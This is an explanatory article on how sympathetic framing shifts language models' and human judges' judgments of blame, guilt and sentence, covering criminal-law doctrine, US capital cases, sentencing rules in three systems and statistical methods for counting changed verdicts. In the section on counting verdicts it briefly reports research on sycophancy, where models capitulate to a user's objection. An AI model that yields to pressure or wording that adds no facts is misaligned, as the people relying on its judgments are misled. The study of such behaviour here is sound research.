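# How sympathetic stories change language models' judgments of blame and guilt

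## Blame, guilt, sentence and how a change of story is tested

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give moral and legal judgments when asked. Users describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong, and researchers provide the facts of a court case and ask for a verdict or a prison term. The answer may change when the story around the act changes, even if the act stays the same. The thief may have had a brutal childhood, the victim may be a frail widow, or the narrator may tell the same events in warmer words. Sympathetic framing means telling a case so that the reader feels for one party. Psychologists and legal scholars first looked for its effects on human judges and jurors, and some of the research on language models reuses their cases.

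A changed answer is not always a mistake, depending on whether the model was asked who is to blame, if the defendant is guilty, or what the sentence should be.

### One act, three questions

Blame is a moral judgment that someone is at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) distinguishes this from the causal sense, in which a hurricane is to blame for a wrecked harbour. It also distinguishes blaming a person from judging that the person deserves blame. On many accounts, blaming involves resentment or some other change of attitude. Experiments on models record only the judgment, usually as a label or a score.

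Guilt is a legal finding that the prosecution has proved every element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt and that no defence applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* explains that in English law, taking someone's property is theft only if the taker acts dishonestly and intends the owner to lose it for good. The sentence is the punishment that a court chooses after a finding of guilt.

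The same fact can affect blame, guilt and sentence differently. Spite towards the victim makes a theft more blameworthy, but it is not an element of the crime. A plan to return the money next week may decide guilt, because it bears on intent. The victim's distress afterwards can lengthen the sentence, but it doesn't affect whether a theft took place. Courts try to keep guilt and sentence separate. The Ninth Circuit's *6.22 Jury Consideration of Punishment*, a model instruction from the federal appeals court for the western United States, bars jurors from considering punishment when deciding whether the government has proved its case.

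Lawyers sort the reasons a defendant can offer by what the defendant admits. A defendant who offers a justification claims that the act was right in the circumstances, as when a man hits an attacker who is strangling him. A defendant who offers an excuse admits that the act was wrong but argues that nobody could fairly have expected better. For example, a driver might smuggle drugs because a gang will otherwise kill her sister. Mitigation does not affect the conviction but is offered as grounds for a lighter punishment, as when a burglar's lawyer tells the court about years of childhood neglect. The legal philosopher John Gardner, in *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, adds denials of responsibility, such as insanity. He keeps these separate from excuses because a person who pleads an excuse still claims to have acted reasonably.

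Gardner also points out that conviction is all or nothing, while punishment comes in degrees. A defence that failed to prevent conviction can therefore return at sentencing as mitigation. Blame outside the law has no all-or-nothing stage, so a person who is partly justified or partly excused is blamed less. A model that assigns less blame after a hard-luck story is doing something people ordinarily do, but a switch from "guilty" to "not guilty" on the same story needs a legal reason.

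### The care worker and the $900

A story can create sympathy through a mitigating backstory, the choice of victim, emotional wording or the viewpoint it takes. A mitigating backstory consists of facts about the wrongdoer's life or situation that the teller offers as a reason for leniency. Backstories and victims bring new facts into the case. Wording and viewpoint, at least in principle, leave the facts unchanged, so it is harder for a reader to justify changing a verdict because of them.

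| Version | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Plain | Dana, a care worker, took $900 from the office safe of the home-care company that employs her. She had no permission and meant to keep the money. |
| Threat | The plain text, plus: That morning a creditor had told her to take the money from the office or he would break her son's arm. |
| Childhood | The plain text, plus: Dana's parents neglected her, and she often went hungry as a child. |
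| Adjectives | The plain text, except that Dana is a "gentle, tireless" care worker, the sum is "a paltry $900" and the company is "vast, faceless". |
| Victim | The plain text, except that the money comes from the bedroom safe of the 84-year-old widow who employs her. |

The plain version is the baseline. Its two sentences describe an act that clearly meets the definition of theft, so a model should answer "guilty".

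The threat version tests whether a model responds to a fact that can change guilt. Duress is a complete defence to many crimes, but a narrow one. The Ninth Circuit's *5.7 Duress, Coercion, or Compulsion (Legal Excuse)* requires a threat of death or serious bodily injury to the defendant or a family member if the defendant does not commit the crime, a well-grounded fear that the threat is real, and no reasonable opportunity to escape. The defendant must prove that each of these is more probable than not. Dana's case might qualify, depending on whether she could have gone to the police. If the creditor had instead threatened to repossess her car, the defence would fail even though the story would still be sad. A careful experimenter would test both threats, because a model that acquits Dana in both cases is responding to the pressure on her and ignoring the legal test.

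A failed plea of duress would still help her at sentencing. The Sentencing Council's *Theft from the person*, the official guideline page for most kinds of theft in England and Wales, treats involvement through coercion or intimidation as a sign of lesser culpability. For a theft worth between £500 and £10,000, roughly Dana's bracket, the starting point at lesser culpability is a fine of about one and a half times weekly income. It rises to a demanding community order at medium culpability, which covers breach of some degree of trust, and to a year in custody for breach of a high degree of trust, although all three thieves are equally guilty.

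The experimenter uses the childhood version to check whether a detail that is relevant to one question also changes the answers to others. Neglect decades ago has no bearing on whether Dana was dishonest on Friday or meant to keep the cash, but it is an accepted consideration at sentencing. Sentencing Council's *M18 Deprived* (2024) lists early experience of loss, neglect or abuse among the disadvantages that courts should consider, because they may affect the offender's responsibility or the impact of the sentence. A model is therefore expected to give a lighter sentence, but it makes an error if it acquits Dana because of the neglect. Philosophers disagree about whether Dana deserves less blame.

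The version that changes only the adjectives should not affect judgments, but it is harder to write than it looks. "Faceless" only adds tone, while "tireless" comes close to evidence of good character. Experimenters who rewrite cases therefore have to check that they haven't added facts. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had two reviewers inspect 100 altered versions of everyday disputes. Both reviewers found the core conflict intact in every version, and 94 percent passed all the checks. The rest failed for reasons such as shifts of tone. The paper also separates edits that preserve the dilemma from edits that add to it. If a narrator newly admits that "this isn't the first time", the admission is partly rhetoric and partly evidence, so a changed verdict could be a response to either.

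Changing the victim from a company to a widow tests how much the victim's identity affects a model's judgment. The elements of theft are the same whoever owns the safe, but at sentencing, deliberately targeting a vulnerable victim raises culpability. Significant emotional distress also moves a theft of this size up a harm category, which at medium culpability changes the starting point from a community order to a year in custody. To isolate sympathy from these lawful considerations, an experimenter would keep the widow in both versions and vary only whether her neighbours like her.

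### Counting changed verdicts

Any two of these texts that differ in one feature form a counterfactual pair. If a model answers "guilty" to the plain version and "not guilty" to the childhood version, the difference may be due to the childhood or to chance, because language models generate text partly at random and can answer the same question differently when asked again.

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three models 500 questions drawn from split US appeals court decisions. They asked each question 20 times in identical words, with the temperature (the randomness setting) at zero. Claude 3.5 named different winners on different runs for 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o for 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 for 50.4 percent. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them; the models had weighed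 the same arguments differently. These percentages are a poor guide to how often two runs of an ordinary case would disagree, because the models are old, the cases were chosen to be hard, and 20 runs give a model many chances to contradict itself. But they do show that setting the temperature to zero isn't enough to make a single run reliable.

Suppose a researcher has 100 cases like Dana's. Adding a neglected childhood changes the verdict in 12 of them, a flip rate of 12 percent. Running the plain texts a second time, unchanged, gives a different verdict in 8, so the noise floor is 8 percent. Reporting only the flip rate would overstate the effect of the childhood, because about 8 verdicts would change without it.

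Subtracting 8 from 12 is better, but the childhood may have mattered in more than four cases. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical AI agents, gives the formula for decisions with two possible outcomes. If p is the chance of a guilty verdict on the plain text and q is the chance on the edited text, one run of each will disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). This equals the average of the two noise floors, 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q), plus (q − p)². Because the shift is squared, an edit that changes the chance of a guilty verdict by ten percentage points in every case adds only one flip per hundred cases to that average.

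Twelve flips against eight could therefore come from four cases that the childhood turns completely. It could equally come from 16 cases in which the chance of a guilty verdict falls from 75 percent to 25 percent. Each of those 16 would flip 37.5 percent of the time on a plain rerun and 62.5 percent of the time after the edit, which makes 6 expected flips against 10, and the other 84 cases need only supply 2 flips of ordinary noise on each side. (With counts this small, a gap of four could also be luck.)

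An edit can even push the flip rate below the floor. If a model acquits 60 percent of the time on the plain text and always acquits when the text includes the defendant's childhood, two plain runs disagree 48 percent of the time, but a plain run and an edited run disagree only 40 percent of the time. A researcher who compared the flip rate with the plain-text floor would find no effect, even though the edit removed every conviction. For this reason Bellibatlu and colleagues warn against treating a flip rate inside the floor as evidence of no effect.

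The floor must also be measured with the same model, question and settings as the flip rate. Across six models, Bellibatlu and colleagues found floors from 2.5 to 23.7 percent. For their main model, the floor was 2.2 percent on whether to escalate a patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent on whether to advise caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no stated criteria. If the same pattern holds for legal and moral judgments, answers to a bare "who is to blame?" will vary more than answers to a question about guilt that spells out the elements of the offence.

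How researchers compute the floor also matters. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found a flip rate of 7.5 percent for trivial edits and 24.3 percent for changes of viewpoint. They compared these rates with a floor of 8.3 percent, the share of disputes on which three identical runs were not unanimous. Three runs have more chances to disagree than two. If only two verdicts are possible, the three-run figure is exactly one and a half times the two-run figure, so a comparable two-run floor would be nearer 5.5 percent. The viewpoint effect is well above both floors, but the finding that trivial edits produce only noise is less secure, because their flip rate falls between the two.

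Rerunning the same prompts changes the overall share of answers choosing each option much less than it changes individual answers, because flips in opposite directions cancel. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reports that rerunning a set of triage dilemmas moved that share by 1.1 percentage points on average, compared with 15 points when the prompt contained an attempt at influence.

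Flips in opposite directions can cancel out, so a flip count alone doesn't show whether a story helped the defendant. If the childhood story produced 12 flips and six went towards conviction, it changed verdicts without helping Dana overall. If ten went towards acquittal and two towards conviction, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about four times in a hundred. The usual method is a signed test, which checks whether the flipped pairs split more unevenly than coin tosses would. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) applies such a test to models that grade text containing noise. The test needs only one run of each version per case, but it can miss the effect of a story that makes the model more lenient in some cases and harsher in others.

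A judgment can move in a clear direction and still be either right or wrong to change. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) study models that revise an answer after a user objects, and criticize the use of a single flip rate because it counts corrections and capitulations alike. Acquitting Dana could be a correction if the new story adds a genuine threat to her son, but it would be a capitulation if the story adds only the words "gentle" and "faceless".

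### Many runs, few cases

The choice of cases can matter as much as the choice of edit. Huang and Zhang compared each user objection with a control that was identical except that it left out the user's line. A mildly worded contrary opinion moved verdicts by about 40 percentage points more on moral vignettes where a model's own answers were already divided than on vignettes where it always gave the same answer. For Anthropic's Sonnet 5, the effect was 91.7 points on its ten most divided vignettes and 25.5 points over the whole set. A test made up of close calls will therefore show a model to be far more suggestible than a test made up of clear-cut cases, even though both measure correctly.

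More runs cannot make up for a narrow choice of cases. Running each version of Dana's story 3,000 times would estimate precisely how a neglected childhood affects Dana's verdict, but would not show whether the same childhood matters in a burglary or a fraud. For this reason, *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of cultural values in language models, uses the scenario as the unit of analysis. It cites a correction from survey statistics called the design effect: 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per case and ρ measures how alike answers to the same case are. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers. If ρ is 0.8, 3,000 answers are equivalent to about 124 independent ones when they come from 100 cases with 30 runs each, but to only 1.25 when they all come from Dana's case.

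Ignoring this is an error that statisticians call pseudoreplication, and it is easy to make with language models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) allows that repeated answers may well be independent draws from one model's range of possible outputs. But they are not independent in the way that answers from different people are. Rewording Dana's story a hundred times helps only a little, because the versions still share one scenario.

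Likewise, in a comparison between models, the unit of analysis is the model, however many answers each one gives, according to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025). Results from one model may not hold for another, even on identical questions. Of the 500 questions Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked, Gemini 1.5 contradicted itself on 252 and Claude 3.5 on 53, but only 24 led all three models tested to contradict themselves.

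## What criminal law lets a sympathetic story change

We need a standard for what a story ought to change before we can call a changed answer an error, however many cases and runs an experiment has. Criminal law provides one. Courts sort the details of a story by which decision they are relevant to, and a detail that jurors must ignore when they decide guilt may take up most of the sentencing hearing.

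### At the verdict

A detail from Dana's life can affect the verdict only if it bears on what she did, her state of mind or whether she has a defence such as duress. If she spent that Friday at her son's hospital bedside, that moving detail is also an alibi. If the company had let her take her wages from the safe a month earlier, she may have believed she had permission, in which case she was not dishonest. Her hungry childhood could affect the verdict only if it had left her with, say, a mental disorder severe enough for an insanity plea, and the plea would then rest on the disorder.

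Self-defence allows more evidence of personal history than most defences, because jurors have to decide whether the defendant believed that force was necessary and, in most American courts, whether that belief was reasonable. Suppose a woman stabs her husband as he walks towards her, and she tells the jury that he has beaten her for ten years. The court admits this history because it helps explain why she took his approach as the start of another attack, but it also makes her sympathetic. Jurors might acquit her out of pity or because they find her fear reasonable, and the verdict would be the same. To separate these two effects in a language model, an experimenter could add a version in which the same beatings came from an earlier husband, now dead. That story is as sad but has much less bearing on whether she had reason to fear the man she stabbed.

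Judges work under the same restriction as jurors. American federal judges swear to administer justice "without respect to persons". *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) collects statements from judges who reject any influence of sympathy on their rulings. Denny Chin, a federal appeals judge, wrote in his essay "Sentencing: A Role for Empathy" that empathy should play no role in determining what the law is. Justice William Brennan of the Supreme Court was a rare exception. He thought a judge's passionate responses were both inevitable and desirable, and credited one of his best-known opinions to empathy for people who stood to lose their welfare payments.

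### Lockett and Eddings

Judges in American death penalty cases have long argued about how a convicted defendant's life story should be allowed to affect the sentence. In a capital trial, the jury first decides guilt. If it convicts, a separate hearing determines whether the sentence is death or prison.

In 1972 the Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as states then applied it, because nothing guided the choice of who would die. Some states responded by making a death sentence automatic for certain crimes. The Court struck down these laws too in 1976, and several justices noted that under earlier automatic death sentences, jurors, who could show mercy only through the verdict, had quite often broken their oaths and refused to convict.

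Ohio tried a middle course. For murders with certain aggravating features, the judge had to impose a death sentence unless the victim had brought on the offence, the offender had acted under duress, coercion or strong provocation, or the crime was mainly the product of psychosis or mental deficiency. None of these applied to Sandra Lockett, who was 21. According to the prosecution, she waited in the car while others robbed a pawnshop. Nobody had planned to kill the owner, but he grabbed the gun and it went off. The judge told the jury that it could infer an intent to kill if the robbery was likely to cause a death, so Lockett's minor part did not prevent a murder conviction. At sentencing, neither her minor part nor a psychologist's favourable view of her chances of rehabilitation helped her, and the judge said that he had no alternative to a death sentence. The man whose finger was on the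 trigger had avoided the risk of execution by pleading guilty and testifying against her.

In *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a death sentence. Writing for himself and three other justices, Chief Justice Warren Burger concluded that in almost every capital case the sentencer must be free to consider any aspect of the defendant's character or record, and any circumstance of the offence, that the defendant offers as a reason for a lesser sentence. He reasoned that an execution cannot be corrected, while a prison term can be softened later by parole or other means, and he limited the rule to capital cases for the same reason. In other cases, he wrote, individualized sentencing is a policy that legislatures have chosen, and he took no position on mandatory minimum sentences.

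Monty Lee Eddings was 16 when he shot an Oklahoma highway patrol officer. His parents had divorced when he was five, there was some evidence that his mother was an alcoholic, and his father hit him with a strap. The trial judge gave great weight to Eddings's youth but believed the law did not allow him to consider the boy's "violent background". Oklahoma's criminal appeals court upheld the death sentence. It reasoned that Eddings knew right from wrong, and that his family history helped explain his behaviour but did not excuse it.

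The Oklahoma court's reasoning would have been sound at the verdict, but the court mistakenly applied the test for guilt to the choice of punishment. A majority of five justices corrected this in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eddings v. Oklahoma* (1982). Sentencers may decide how much weight a bad childhood deserves, but they may not refuse to consider it. The majority called it "a false consistency" to treat different offenders alike by ignoring their differences.

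This rule governs what a sentencer considers but doesn't dictate the sentence. A judge who considers the evidence of the beatings and still imposes death has obeyed it. If a model gives Dana the same sentence whether or not the prompt describes her childhood, we can't tell from that whether it weighed the neglect and found it unimportant or never considered it.

### "Mere sympathy"

Albert Brown raped and murdered a 15-year-old girl in California. At the penalty hearing, 13 witnesses testified for him. Relatives described him as peaceful, a psychiatrist attributed the killing to shame and fear over sexual dysfunction, and Brown asked the jury for mercy. The judge told jurors to weigh the mitigating evidence but warned them against "mere sentiment, conjecture, sympathy, passion, prejudice, public opinion or public feeling". The jury sentenced him to death. California's highest court reversed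 the sentence because the instruction kept jurors from acting on the sympathy that Brown's evidence was meant to arouse.

In *California v. Brown* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the instruction by five votes to four. Chief Justice William Rehnquist's majority opinion relied on the word "mere". He reasoned that a reasonable juror who had just heard three days of favourable testimony would take the instruction to exclude only sympathy not based on the evidence, rather than think the judge wanted all the testimony ignored. Rehnquist added that emotion unrelated to the evidence was far more likely to hurt a capital defendant than to help one.

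Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed. She wrote that evidence about a defendant's background is relevant because of a long-held belief that people whose crimes stem from disadvantage or from emotional and mental problems may be less culpable. The sentence should therefore be "a reasoned moral response" to the defendant's background, character and crime. On this account, a juror uses the defendant's childhood to judge culpability, then uses that judgment to decide the sentence, and need not feel anything while doing so. O'Connor conceded that an instruction against sympathy could mislead jurors into ignoring the background too, and she wanted the California court to check whether that had happened.

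Justice Brennan, dissenting, thought it likely. He argued that the details of Eddings's childhood had been relevant because they could evoke sympathy, so an instruction to disregard sympathy negated the effect of the evidence. He also disputed the majority's reading of "mere". If "mere" distinguishes sympathy that is tied to the evidence from sympathy that is not, it must do the same for every word in the list, and nobody believes that a juror may act on prejudice so long as it is tied to the evidence.

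A few years earlier, the California Supreme Court had taken the middle view that sympathy is an emotion and cannot itself be a mitigating factor, but may properly influence a jury's choice when it arises from mitigating evidence. That describes how people decide better than O'Connor's view does, though it gives jurors no way to tell when they have felt too much sympathy. The U.S. Supreme Court stayed with O'Connor's view in *Saffle v. Parks* (1990), where the majority saw nothing in the earlier cases to stop a state from requiring a reasoned moral response instead of an emotional one.

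Researchers can't observe whether a jury's response was reasoned or merely sympathetic, but they can give a language model different versions of the same case. One version would leave out the defendant's childhood, a second would list the facts of it plainly, and a third would tell the same facts movingly. If the sentence the model gives differs between the first and second versions, O'Connor's reasoned response could be the cause. A difference between the second and third would come only from how the facts were told, which is about as close as an experiment can get to isolating mere sympathy.

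### The victim's story

A prosecutor can use sympathy too. In 1983 John Booth and an accomplice robbed and murdered an elderly couple, Irvin and Rose Bronstein, in their Baltimore home. Maryland law required a victim impact statement, an account of the harm a crime did to the victim or their family. The Bronsteins' relatives described the couple's devoted marriage of 53 years, and the sleeplessness, depression and overshadowed family wedding that followed the murders. The son said that his parents had been "butchered like animals". The jury sentenced Booth to death.

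In *Booth v. Maryland* (1987), decided five months after *Brown*, the U.S. Supreme Court threw out a death sentence by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell's majority opinion held that a capital jury should judge the defendant's blameworthiness, and that killers often know nothing about the families their victims will leave behind. Powell warned that if jurors heard statements from the victim's relatives, a defendant's life might depend on how articulate the relatives were or how admired the victim was in the community. The defence could hardly reply without attacking the victim's character. Powell also thought the relatives' opinions of the crime and of Booth could only inflame the jury.

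The ban on evidence of the victim's character and the family's grief lasted four years. Pervis Payne had stabbed Charisse Christopher and her two-year-old daughter, Lacie, to death and badly wounded her three-year-old son, Nicholas. At sentencing, Payne's witnesses testified that he was caring, good with children and unusually polite for a prisoner. The prosecutor asked Nicholas's grandmother one question, about how the murders had affected him, and she said that he cried for his mother and sister. The prosecutor then focused much of the closing argument on the boy, and the jury sentenced Payne to death.

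In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Payne's sentence and overruled *Booth*. Rehnquist argued that the crime and the punishment both depend partly on the harm done, not only on blameworthiness. A robber who shoots at a guard and kills him may face execution, while one whose gun misfires may not, although the two are equally blameworthy. Rehnquist counted a family's grief as part of the harm. He also thought it unfair that Payne could present almost unlimited evidence of his good qualities while the state could say nothing about the people he had killed. A defendant could still appeal if victim impact evidence made the trial fundamentally unfair. The ruling allows states to admit such evidence but does not require them to, as O'Connor stressed in a separate opinion. It also left in place the ban on relatives' opinions about the crime, the defendant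 and the right sentence.

Rehnquist's answer on the worth of victims is weaker than the rest. He wrote that such evidence is generally meant to show each victim's uniqueness, and that prosecutors do not offer it to suggest that killing a devoted parent is worse than killing a reprobate. That describes the purpose of the evidence, but Powell was worried about its effect on jurors, which psychologists have since tested in experiments. Both opinions treat comparing victims' worth as improper. A model may properly respond to how much the 84-year-old widow suffered when Dana robbed her, but it should not give Dana a longer sentence because the neighbours adored the widow.

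### Ordinary sentences in three systems

Most defendants never face execution, so *Lockett* does not protect them, and how much their past can count depends on ordinary sentencing law.

A judge in a US federal court starts by calculating a sentencing range, in months, from the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's criminal record. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* describes this range as one of several factors that judges must consider under 18 U.S.C. § 3553(a). Another factor is the defendant's history and characteristics, and judges may set a sentence above or below the range.

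Until November 2025, judges took an intermediate step of considering whether the manual itself authorized a "departure" from the range. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Compilation of Deleted Departure Provisions* (2025) preserves the rules for that step, which limited how much a defendant's hardships could count. Education, employment record and family ties were "not ordinarily relevant". Drug or alcohol dependence ordinarily did not justify a lower sentence, and gambling addiction never did. Mental and emotional conditions counted only if they were present to an unusual degree. Youth could justify leniency, and the policy statement on age listed adverse childhood experiences among the factors that can draw young people into crime. But another policy statement, section 5H1.12, ruled out a disadvantaged upbringing as a ground for departure.

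The U.S. Sentencing Commission has deleted these provisions. Its *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) records a steady fall in departures over two decades as judges turned to the broader statutory factors. The Commission did not intend the deletion to change outcomes, and judges may still rely on the facts that the old rules covered. The manual no longer tells a judge to discount Dana's childhood, but a model trained on older editions may still state that family ties are not ordinarily relevant.

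The latest amendments to the federal sentencing guidelines change little about what a sympathetic story can affect. They are set to take effect on 1 November 2026 (U.S. Sentencing Commission, *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts*, 2026). Resch's *U.S. Sentencing Commission* (2026) lists the subjects of all seven, including drug offences, inflation adjustments and cases with several counts. None of them is personal background or a reduction for rehabilitation after the offence, which the Commission had proposed in December 2025 (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2025). Victims' stories may gain some weight in fraud and embezzlement cases, where the law firm Benesch reports a partial shift of focus from money lost to other kinds of injury (*New Sentencing Guidelines for Economic Crimes Effective November 1, 2026*, 2026).

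In England and Wales, the judge chooses a starting point for the sentence, then adjusts it for aggravating and mitigating factors. The Sentencing Council's guidelines list personal mitigating factors, including the deprived background that counts in Dana's favour, remorse, good character, immaturity, mental disorder and caring for dependent relatives. The judge decides how much weight to give each. Forgiveness is not on the list, and the Court of Appeal held in *R v Perks* (2000) that a victim's view of the right sentence should not normally affect it. The Court made exceptions where the sentence is adding to the victim's distress and where forgiveness shows that the victim has suffered less than one would expect.

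Chinese courts treat forgiveness differently. *ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models write a court's reasoning and ruling, using 3,462 real Chinese judgments, 1,022 of them criminal. For each defendant, it checks whether the model has recognized that a mitigating circumstance is present. Its examples are voluntary surrender, confession, remorse, restitution, compensation and obtaining the victim's forgiveness, all of which happen after the crime. A deprived childhood is not among them, though the list is not presented as complete.

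If Dana repays the $900 and the widow forgives her, a lighter sentence would be normal in China. In England, the repayment would help mainly as a sign of remorse, and the forgiveness usually wouldn't help at all. An experimenter who adds a forgiving victim to a case needs to tell the model which country's law applies. Otherwise, the experimenter can't know whether a shorter sentence is a mistake.

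The systems also differ over threats. Duress can lead to an acquittal in American and English courts, but under article 28 of China's Criminal Law, a person coerced into joining a crime is still an offender, who should receive a reduced punishment or none. The table shows how the law usually treats each kind of detail in non-capital cases.

| Detail in the story | At the verdict | Sentence: US federal courts | Sentence: England and Wales | Sentence: China |
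|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of death or serious injury | US and England: yes, if it meets the test for duress. China: it mainly affects punishment | Yes | Yes, as lower culpability | Yes, reduced punishment or none |
| Earlier violence by the victim | Yes, if it bears on self-defence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neglected or deprived childhood | No, unless it bears on state of mind or a defence | Yes, at the judge's discretion | Yes, a listed factor | Not among the usual examples |
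| Confession | Only as evidence of guilt | Yes, as acceptance of responsibility | Yes | Yes |
| Remorse | No | Yes, as acceptance of responsibility | Yes, a listed factor | Yes |
| Repaying the victim afterwards | No | Yes, as acceptance of responsibility | Yes, mainly as a sign of remorse | Yes, in its own right |
| Victim's forgiveness | No | The judge may hear it, with no set reduction | Rarely | Yes, in its own right |
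| Harm to the victim | Only if the definition of the crime includes it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Victim's popularity or social worth | No | No | No | No |
| Emotional wording that adds no fact | No | No | No | No |

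## Experiments with human judges and sympathetic litigants

Court records rarely show whether judges keep sympathy out of their legal rulings, because no two real defendants differ only in how likeable they are. Researchers have therefore tested judges with counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of a case that differ only in how sympathetic the litigant is. Unlike a language model, a judge who has read one version can't read the other afresh, so each judge sees only one, and researchers compare the rulings of the two groups.

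### The forged visa and five other cases

Wistrich and colleagues ran their experiments between 2008 and 2013, at 18 sessions they led at training events for judges. Before each talk, they asked the judges to decide a few short written cases. About 1,800 judges from the United States and Canada took part, most of them from trial courts. They answered anonymously and did not know that a second version of each case existed.

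The case that drew the most answers from judges concerned a Peruvian man who had pasted a forged US visa into his genuine passport. The judges decided whether this counted as forging an identification document. Half of them read that he had come to earn money to pay for his nine-year-old daughter's liver transplant, and the other half read that a drug cartel had hired him to track down someone who had stolen from it. The definition of forgery doesn't include his purpose, yet 60 percent of judges found forgery in the cartel version, compared with 44 percent in the transplant version.

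The 100 federal judges in this group also chose a sentence, and judges may consider a defendant's purpose when sentencing. They could have ruled the same way on forgery in both versions and shown sympathy only in the prison term. They did give the father less time than the cartel's man, with averages of 2.9 and 5.3 months among judges who found no forgery, and 5.2 and 7.9 months among those who did. Wistrich and colleagues conclude that sympathy also affected how the federal judges read the law. The federal figures support that only weakly, since 19 of 39 judges found forgery for the father and 36 of 57 for the cartel's man, a difference that chance could easily produce. The firm evidence comes from all 491 rulings combined.

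The table shows the share of judges who ruled for the litigant in each version, except in the last row, which shows damages. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if changing the story had no effect.

| Legal question | More sympathetic version | Less sympathetic version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is pasting a fake visa into a real passport forgery? | Father of a sick child: 56% | Cartel's hired man: 40% | 0.0003 |
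| Does a doctor's statement obtained after the arrest satisfy a medical marijuana law? | Accountant, 55, dying of bone cancer: 84% | Unemployed 19-year-old on probation, with mild seizures: 54% | 0.0002 |
| May a jail strip-search everyone it admits? | Student arrested at a protest: 84% suing alone, 65% suing for a class | Armed robber: 50% suing alone, 51% suing for a class | Below 0.001 |
| Can a bankrupt debtor escape a credit card debt that looks fraudulent? | Trip to nurse a mother with cancer: 52% | Spring break trip: 32% | 0.004 |
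| Must a court exclude drugs found after a questionable drug test? | Marijuana: 56% | Heroin: 45% | 0.08 |
| How much should a polluter pay in punitive damages? | Polluter from the home state: median $1 million | Polluter from a neighbouring state: median $1.5 million | Below 0.05 |

The first four differences have strong statistical support, but the credit card case has a design weakness. Its debtor had never earned more than the minimum wage, lost a new job by going to Florida, and charged $3,276 to a new card there. The 201 bankruptcy judges had to decide whether the debtor had run up the debt knowing it could not be repaid. Wistrich and colleagues concede that someone who travels to nurse a parent may seem less likely to have planned to cheat the bank, which would make the story relevant evidence. Changing the debtor from Janice to Jared made no significant difference.

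The other two differences are weaker. The drug result was significant (p = 0.04) only when the researchers left out a group of New York administrative judges, who had read a version with less heroin in it. Excluding the evidence also harms the public more when the drug is heroin, regardless of how the judge feels about the defendant. In the pollution case, no one's story was sadder than anyone else's, so it measures judges' loyalty to their own state. Its result was significant on one statistical test but borderline on another.

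Experience did not make judges less susceptible to sympathy. In the visa case, the gap was 16 points among experienced judges and 13 among new ones. Specialization did not reliably help either. Canadian judges who specialized in criminal trials treated the two marijuana defendants almost identically (76 and 74 percent), but there were only 36 of them. Bankruptcy judges, who regularly decide the kind of dispute they were given, showed a gap of 20 points.

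The strip-search case hints at what might reduce the influence of sympathy. When the student sued on behalf of everyone the jail had searched, her advantage over the robber fell from 34 points to 14. Wistrich and colleagues suspect that the judges then pictured the other people arrested, most of whom resembled the robber more than the student. The evidence for this is borderline (p = 0.07). In an earlier version with 60 Ohio appellate judges, 63 percent sided with a robber and 48 percent with a Catholic nun arrested at an antiwar protest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

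Legal theorists have long disagreed about how judges decide cases. Formalists hold that judges apply the legal rule or precedent alone, while realists hold that they also respond to fairness, sympathy and other matters outside the rule. Wistrich and colleagues claim support only for a "tame" realism, in which sympathy sways decisions that the law has left open. Their cases were all close calls or depended on vague legal tests, so the results don't show what judges do when the law is clear. The cases also had no neutral version, so the results don't show whether the judges' pity helped the father or their disgust hurt the man working for the cartel.

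### Two generals

Judges who have only one page to read may rely on the litigant's story because they have nothing else to go on. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges attending a programme at Harvard far more material and 55 minutes to work through it. The judges received tablets with briefs from both sides, a statement of agreed facts, the trial judgment, the statute and a precedent. The case was adapted slightly from a real appeal at the international tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia.

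The defendant had been the most senior officer in the army of a country bordering Bosnia. He had sent ammunition, fuel and officers' pay to an armed group in Bosnia, knowing it was attacking civilians, and the trial court had sentenced him to 27 years for aiding and abetting war crimes. The appeal depended on whether aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed" at the crimes. If it does, the conviction had to be overturned, because the prosecution agreed that his help was not specifically directed at them.

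Spamann and Klöhn varied the defendant and the precedent independently in a two-by-two design. According to their *Online Appendix*, some judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who expressed deep regret at the bloodshed and had become vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission. Others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who had told the trial court that his only regret was "that too few of Serbia's enemies died". The judges had to decide only whether the defendant was guilty, and none of these details, including the remorse, bears on that. Because the defendants differ in both nationality and remorse, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

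Both precedents came from the tribunal's own appeals chamber, and both were weak enough that a lawyer could argue against following them. One described specific direction as part of aiding and abetting, but only in passing, while defining a different form of liability. The other rejected the requirement outright, but the accused in that case had served in the same army as the killers.

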